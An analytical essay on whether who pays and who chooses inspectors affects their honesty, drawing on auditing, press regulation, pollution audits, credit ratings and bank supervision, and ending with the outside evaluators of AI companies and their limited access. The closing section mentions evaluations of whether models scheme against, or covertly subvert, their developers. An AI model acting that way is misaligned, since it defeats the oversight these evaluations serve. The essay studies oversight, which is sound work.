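Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) made a better comparison in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* Some governments, including China's, would not let American inspectors in, so Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with similar companies whose auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

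Investors seem to have trusted a company's profit figures more once its auditor came under the new system. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) compared companies whose auditors became subject to inspection at different times, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to profit announcements after the change.

The PCAOB's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so these rates probably overstate the share of all audits with serious deficiencies.

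The PCAOB has punished audit firms less often than its inspectors have found faults. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits that inspectors had found at the four largest firms by 2019. The PCAOB had brought only 18 cases against those firms or their staff and imposed $6.5 million in fines. It has been tougher since then, and in 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over cheating in training exams.

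A levy also does not stop staff from wanting jobs at the firms they inspect. A PCAOB employee who moved to KPMG in 2015 brought confidential information about which audits the inspectors would examine, and others at the PCAOB later leaked more. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle with the SEC over its use of the information and over cheating on exams.

### Cuts to the accounting board's budget

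The levy protects the PCAOB from companies and audit firms, but not from the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC could dismiss the PCAOB's members without showing misconduct. New SEC leaders replaced all five members in 2017 and removed the chair in 2021. In July 2025 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted, as part of a budget bill, to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan because it broke the rules on what such a bill may contain.

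The PCAOB then adopted a smaller budget under pressure from the SEC, which approved it in January 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Levy | about $375 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Staff at year's end | 864 | 817 (expected) | −5.4% |

CFO Dive (2026) reported that the PCAOB chair's pay fell by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), Atkins said that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies and that control of the budget was a crucial check on the PCAOB's power.

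None of this shows that the SEC wanted to protect bad auditors. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* does not describe the reduction as a major cut, and a public body with a guaranteed income needs someone to check its spending. But the PCAOB's members now know that the SEC can halve the chair's salary and end a career. The 2002 law largely moved the funder's power over the overseer from the audit firms to political appointees.

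### British advertisers and newspapers

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has judged complaints about British advertisements since 1962. In 1974 a government minister threatened legislation unless the system improved, and the industry responded by creating a levy to give the ASA a steady income. Advertisers pay an extra 0.1% on most advertising space, or £1,000 on a £1 million campaign. A separate company, the Advertising Standards Board of Finance, collects the levy and does not tell the ASA who has paid, so the ASA cannot go easy on big contributors.

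This levy is voluntary, but advertisers who refuse to pay it are still bound by the rules, because the ASA judges everyone's advertisements.

The ASA cannot impose fines. It publishes its rulings and asks newspapers, websites and poster companies not to carry an offending advertisement. If an advertiser persists, the ASA can refer it to government enforcers. In 2008 it referred the airline Ryanair to the Office of Fair Trading after ruling against the airline's advertising seven times in two years. Broadcasters have to comply, because the communications regulator Ofcom can punish those that don't.

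This works much less well on people who can reach the public without a newspaper or broadcaster. In 2021 the ASA examined posts by 122 social media influencers and found that only 35% of their advertisements were clearly labelled as such. It began publicly naming repeat offenders and bought advertisements on Instagram to warn their followers. Critics complain that rulings often come after a campaign has ended. In 2023 the British government decided that self-regulation was not enough to stop fraudulent online advertisements and promised new laws, but it left the ASA in charge of ordinary advertisers.

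In 1991 newspapers copied the advertisers' funding system for the Press Complaints Commission, which was a much weaker overseer. A separate company collected the commission's money from publishers. The publisher Northern & Shell stopped paying, and from January 2011 the commission no longer handled complaints about its papers, which included the *Daily Express*. In 2009 the commission reported that it had found no evidence that phone hacking at the *News of the World* went beyond one reporter. It had to withdraw the report in 2011, when the scale of the hacking became clear.

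After a public inquiry, most national newspapers joined the new Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) in 2014. Publishers fund it through the Regulatory Funding Company, which they run. Members sign contracts, so they can no longer leave at will. IPSO can order a newspaper to print a correction and decide where it goes. In 2016, *The Sun* had to mention on its front page that its headline "Queen backs Brexit" had broken the rules.

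IPSO can also fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systematic breaches, but it did not fine anyone in its first ten years. Joseph Pilling, a former civil servant whom IPSO appointed to review it, concluded in 2016 that it was independent and effective. But the Media Standards Trust, a charity, had judged before IPSO opened that its design met only 12 of the inquiry's 38 recommendations for a regulator, and objected, among other things, to the publishers' control of the money. Perhaps no publisher deserved a fine in those ten years, but IPSO could have found out only by opening a formal investigation of a newspaper's standards.

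In 2013, Parliament passed a law to put outside pressure on publishers. It would have made many newspapers pay both sides' legal costs, even in cases they won, unless they joined a regulator that an independent panel had approved. IPSO never applied for approval. Ministers never brought that part of the law into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Newspapers had raised the serious objection that it would punish them for publishing true stories, but its repeal left IPSO's members with little to fear if IPSO is lenient.

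### Which conditions matter?

INPO, the PCAOB and the ASA have all been stricter than IPSO, but they are not strict for the same reasons.

| Overseer | Who could reduce its income | Who can act if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | The utilities on its board | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| PCAOB | The SEC | The SEC |
| ASA | Advertisers who refuse the charge | Trading standards officials and Ofcom |
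| IPSO | Publishers, through their funding company | Courts, if someone sues a newspaper |

Shared reputation gave nuclear companies a reason to want strict inspections. That reason cannot be enough on its own, because chemical companies had it too after Bhopal and their programme punished nobody. The motive is also weaker for newspapers, because readers who lose trust in one paper may buy a rival, and a paper can profit from an intrusive story even if the story damages the press as a whole.

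The British bodies provide a rough test of how much it helps to have a separate organisation collect the funds. The advertising and press regulators used almost the same arrangement, with very different results. Hiding the payers' names may protect the ASA from favouritism, but the ASA also had newspapers and broadcasters that would refuse an advertisement and officials who could go to court, while the press regulator had nothing similar.

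A government backstop is a better-supported explanation. It fits the timing of events at Peach Bottom, the creation of the advertising levy after a minister's threat, and laboratory games in which self-regulators investigated more when a government might step in. The two real cases are only suggestive, because other things changed at the same time.

The evidence is strongest for the power to inspect. In Lamoreaux's study, large foreign companies listed in the United States owed the levy whether or not the PCAOB could inspect their auditors. The funding was the same in both groups, so it cannot explain why the inspected auditors did better. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the PCAOB would have been weaker if audit firms had paid for it voluntarily. The PCAOB's record since 2002 cannot separate the effects of the levy from those of its legal powers, because Congress gave it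 both in the same law.

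## Does changing who pays change what inspectors report?

Scandals cannot show how much it matters who pays an overseer, because the public learns only of the failures that somebody exposes. Suppose 100 overseers are paid by the organisations they police, another 100 are paid from a levy, and 20 in each group are captured. Journalists distrust the first group, so they expose half of its captured overseers but only a tenth of those in the second. The public then knows of ten scandals in the first group and two in the second, so the levy seems to prevent capture even though the capture rate is the same in both groups.

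Quiet capture is hard to count because a captured overseer's files can look normal. An inspector who reports no violations may have visited an honest company or may have ignored violations.

It is also hard to tell how much funding mattered in reforms like those in cycling and American auditing, because people who reform an oversight body after a scandal usually change several things at once. Inspectors may be more careful for a few years afterward, however they are funded.

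A better test compares similar inspections under different arrangements. Ideally, someone also measures the truth separately.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that met both conditions. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their environmental audits.

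Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

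Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator only skimmed the reports. Companies asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did nothing with them, but the court refused.

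The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. They made four changes for the first group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid.
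- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Nobody announced these back-checks in advance.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

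Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table gives approximate results, calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
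| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%.

Auditors under the usual system seem to have invented figures that would not attract attention. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

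Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A standard deviation describes how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere.

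The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit. More honest auditing therefore reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to punish them.

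The size of the reduction is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

### Which of the changes mattered?

The researchers made all four changes together, so the experiment does not show that paying auditors from a central pool made them honest. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient firms would attract more work even if the money came from a pool. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe.

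Duflo and colleagues found some evidence about the effect of the accuracy bonus separately from the rest of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports in the other group did not jump. Who paid the auditors and how they were chosen did not change at that point, so the bonus probably made auditors more truthful. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the bonus began for everyone in the reformed group at once, and something else could have changed at the same time.

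Audit firms that had recently had a reading back-checked also became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers treat this finding as tentative, but if it is right, outside checks can make auditors more honest even under that arrangement.

Higher fees alone probably had little effect on what inspectors reported. Firms that inspected plants under both systems earned extra income from the reformed one, yet they still reported less pollution at plants that paid them directly.

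The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so plants in the reformed group did not pay for their audits. A permanent scheme would need a levy or public money. The researchers put the total cost of the reforms, including pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but both figures depend on strong assumptions. Two years may also have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who checked them.

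### Bond ratings before and after 1974

The history of bond ratings gives a better idea of how changing who pays affects judgments when little else changes. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and a better rating usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged investors for its ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier.

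*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings until S&P switched to charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market would have affected Moody's ratings too, so it cannot easily explain why S&P's ratings rose to match them.

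S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving a typical issuer about $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. S&P had more to gain from pleasing issuers that paid high fees, and issuers with weak credit benefited more from a generous rating.

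The study's main weakness is that a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that the agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. A company may share more confidential information with an agency it has hired, so S&P's earlier ratings could have been too harsh because it knew too little. This could also explain why the ratings of weaker companies rose most, since outsiders may have known least about them. Both studies found that ratings became more generous, but they reached different conclusions about whether this was a fault.

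### Do investors pay for better ratings?

Newer research gives little reason to think that ratings become reliable when investors pay. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. Neither way of paying produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. Egan-Jones fell between two of the issuer-paid agencies in strictness. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

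Investors may also prefer flattering ratings. Regulators often make financial institutions hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so an institution that wants a risky, high-yielding bond may want it rated favorably. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields.

In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants acting as raters rated a company higher if an important client would profit from a rise in the value of the company's securities, and lower if the client had bet on a fall. This bias was smaller when the company's own investors were sophisticated, perhaps because participants expected them to notice a distorted rating.

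Agencies with different payers may still improve one another. Research summarised by CFA Institute (2014) found that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began rating companies that S&P already covered. But when Fitch entered the market, the established agencies became friendlier to issuers, apparently because they had to compete for the same customers. A second overseer is therefore more useful if it does not depend on the same funder as the first.

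### Factory inspections

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. These audits can fail. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors certified its working conditions. Some victims could not escape because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred.

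*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out all of them. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or an intermediary such as its agent paid for others.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The researchers accounted for lasting differences between factories, the year, the size of the audit team and whether the factory knew the auditors were coming. Other factors had effects of similar size. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations, so about four courses would offset the effect of who paid.

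Inspection teams also reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had inspected the factory before. This fits the theory behind proposals to rotate company auditors, which is that auditors become biased gradually and without intending to.

The study was not designed mainly to test the effect of who pays, and brands usually chose the payer, so the assignment was not random. Interviews suggested that brands did not base this choice on a factory's record, but they might still have paid for the audits they cared about most and demanded more thorough work. The study also had no back-checks, so the 8% is only a difference between two sets of reports, and auditors could have missed many more violations in both. In Gujarat, the researchers discovered the scale of false reporting only by measuring the pollution again.

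### When the law decides who inspects

Bank examinations can also show how much inspectors differ when they apply the same rules. In the United States, a bank licensed by a state also has a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, so a bank cannot arrange for the more lenient supervisor to come in a bad year.

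*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how federal and state supervisors rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, while state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. A switch from state to federal supervision worsened a bank's rating by about a third of a standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest for management quality, probably the part of the rating that leaves most room for judgement.

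The leniency seems to have contributed to bank failures, which were more common in states whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision. There were signs that they adjusted their accounts before a federal examination, so the ratings may understate the difference between supervisors.

The main weakness here is that the study compares supervisors rather than payers. State and federal agencies differ in their staff, budgets and political surroundings, so their ratings cannot show what would happen if only the source of money changed. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the state supervisors' leniency mostly to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the theory that supervisors went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them later.

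The rotation also covered only banks with a recent rating of 1 or 2, so the study provides little evidence about how the supervisors treated banks already in serious trouble. Supervision was stricter before the rotation, when state and federal supervisors oversaw a bank together, than after they began alternating.

Italy offers a more direct test of who should choose the inspector. Mayors used to appoint the auditors who checked their towns' accounts. A reform passed in 2011 replaced this with a random draw from a pool of experts, although the towns still paid the auditors. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town adopted the new method when its sitting auditor's term ended. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with those still waiting.

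Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that selecting auditors at random improved towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments, largely because the towns raised more tax. The improvement was greatest where the risk of capture had been highest, and it was also greater where the auditors had more expertise, which is a reason to be selective about who enters the pool.

Barone, Conti and colleagues, in *Auditors conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse, mainly in towns with low social capital (weaker trust and cooperation among residents). Those towns' accounts also had fewer of the unusual digit patterns that can indicate made-up figures. Barone and colleagues took this as a sign that the new auditors had made towns report their finances more truthfully.

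Both studies support random selection, but one relies on towns' finances improving and the other on their getting worse. These findings could be compatible, since honest accounts might look worse at first and lead to better management later. But without a separate check on the towns' books, it is difficult to tell whether a town became more honest or ran into trouble.

### Payment, selection and checking

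The evidence suggests that who pays matters, but changing the payer alone may have only a modest effect. The effect was about a fifth of a category in the bond ratings and about 0.6 violations per factory audit. The 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat was much more impressive, but the researchers measured different things, and the Gujarat auditors had far more room to improve. It would be unwise to expect a similar result from changing only the payer.

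There is a good case for not letting people choose who inspects them. Random assignment was part of the successful package in Gujarat, and it seems to have helped in Italy even though the towns kept paying. But the rotation of bank supervisors shows that examiners can still differ in strictness when banks cannot choose them.

Of the three Gujarat reforms, checking auditors' work has the strongest support, partly because of evidence from outside these studies. Reports in Gujarat became more accurate when auditors' pay began to depend on back-checks, and foreign companies' audits improved when American inspectors could review the auditors' work. If a sports federation moved its integrity unit's budget into a central pool but still chose the unit's head and let nobody review its cases, it would be copying only central funding, the reform with the least separate evidence behind it.

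Some overseers' work is harder to check than a pollution reading. An engineer can remeasure the smoke from the same chimney within a couple of weeks, but a reviewer who doubts a bribery investigation may find that witnesses have changed their stories or that documents have disappeared. The reviewer may also have no way to recover evidence that the first investigator chose not to collect.

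## Who pays the people who test advanced AI models, and what can the companies control?

In Gujarat, researchers could check a pollution audit by going back to the same chimney. An AI evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or checks its safety claims, usually needs the company's permission to do anything similar. Anyone can buy access to a model that is already on sale, but the company controls access to its unreleased models, its training records and the people who built the models. Even an evaluator with plenty of money from elsewhere has to ask the company for that access.

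### The evaluators and their funders

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, and in late 2025 METR (2025) was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge customers. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they lower its general costs. But METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and it could use donations to buy the ones it needs for public models.

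Personal ties may matter more than tokens. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR staff who deal with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That may be right, but most people who know enough to assess these models have friends who build them. The nuclear industry's overseer had the same problem and borrowed a third of its inspectors from the utilities.

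AI companies can also offer evaluators jobs. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in 2026 had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly work against their developers. Philanthropists, including the foundation Open Philanthropy, paid for much of its early work, and it now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, including stress tests of OpenAI's training meant to prevent scheming. It could therefore end up judging methods it helped to study, much as an auditor may have to approve an accounting method it accepted the year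 before.

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave and builds tools for examining them. It is taking no payment from OpenAI for its current assessment at the company, but OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing devices and desks.

Goodfire, a company with investors, sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Anthropic bought a small stake in 2025, so a rival of OpenAI partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information discussed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire reportedly refused, but owners who might one day sell to OpenAI still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the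 work looks a lot like ordinary contracting.

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It has said that it offers assessors money or free computing, that some decline as a matter of policy, and that payment never depends on the result. That promise rules out a bonus for a favorable result, but an assessor who wants another contract could still be tempted to be lenient.

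### Anthropic's two kinds of evaluator

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company comparable to an employee's. Anthropic has since made very different arrangements with its two main evaluators.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation partnership on 18 September. Accenture, a global consulting firm, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Each side expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

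Anthropic considers an evaluator independent if it holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably does not depend on Anthropic financially. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps other businesses adopt AI. A damning finding about Claude could hurt a product that Accenture relies on. Critics of auditing had a similar worry about firms that hoped to sell consulting services to their audit clients.

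The second arrangement involves no reported fee. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. The six staff have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

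Amodei compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges rightly objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. A bank that shut out its supervisors could lose its licence, whereas Anthropic would lose some of its reputation for shutting out METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and six people could hardly follow everything at a company of that size.

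### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising evaluators the same level of access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its rules also provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

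This falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's offer. Mowshowitz agrees, but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this and that it chose credible partners.

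| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Agreed models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions, and a say over what staff tell Apollo | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

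Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week examination, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives or to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

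The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious limit. Transluce will work with at least one such model, and if it finds a problem, the board committee will know but the public will not. That problem could matter more than one in a model that thousands of outsiders have already tested.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for the six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

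Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an offhand remark that turns out to be wrong. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a problem that left no written record, OpenAI can keep the details out of the published findings by declining to confirm them. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

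METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it cannot examine others. It at least knows that the other runs exist, and so will its readers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

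The August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than its precautions, and Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for such a speed-up. The public version described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR was able to read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and left this out of the public version. METR used the private figures to calculate that research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before on one of Anthropic's main measures.

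The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the company thought it might be to doubling. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that the company had understated the acceleration. METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

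METR published its own measurements on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

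Part of the evidence came from an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. A figure of 1.1 would mean that the pace had barely changed, and 2.9 would mean that Anthropic was making nearly three years of progress in one year at the earlier pace. An outsider would need the other evidence that METR saw to choose between these figures.

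METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work, but said the redacted details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

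The explanation is plausible, because a description of what had sped up Anthropic's research would be valuable to its competitors, and people who worry about AI progress outrunning safety work have reason not to want every lab to have it. But the same redactions would suit a company that wanted to make the acceleration look less certain than it is. Only METR and Anthropic can check either possibility against the evidence, and METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

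METR had one protection that the accounting profession's old oversight board lacked, because it could tell readers when a redaction mattered to its conclusions. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and disclosed that Anthropic had dropped, partway through, a planned check on how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not hiding a known result, but outsiders would very much like to know how much of its computing power an AI company devotes to safety.

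METR did most of this work before Anthropic announced the new terms in October, so it is an imperfect guide to how those terms will operate. The assessment's own terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The word "narrow" will mean little if redactions under the new terms remove as much as these did.

The assessment may have had some effect. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July. The company may have been about to announce that it had met the threshold anyway.

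### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A company that pays for a test can also influence who sees the questions. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians. Existing models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%.

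OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch first acknowledged this in a revision of its paper published on the day OpenAI announced o3, and few people noticed. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Some of them might have refused to help a company improve its models.

Epoch then explained that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

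Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was genuine. But outsiders had to rely on the two organisations' assurances. Epoch kept back the solutions to about 50 problems as a check. If a model had memorised the other answers, it should do noticeably worse on these problems.

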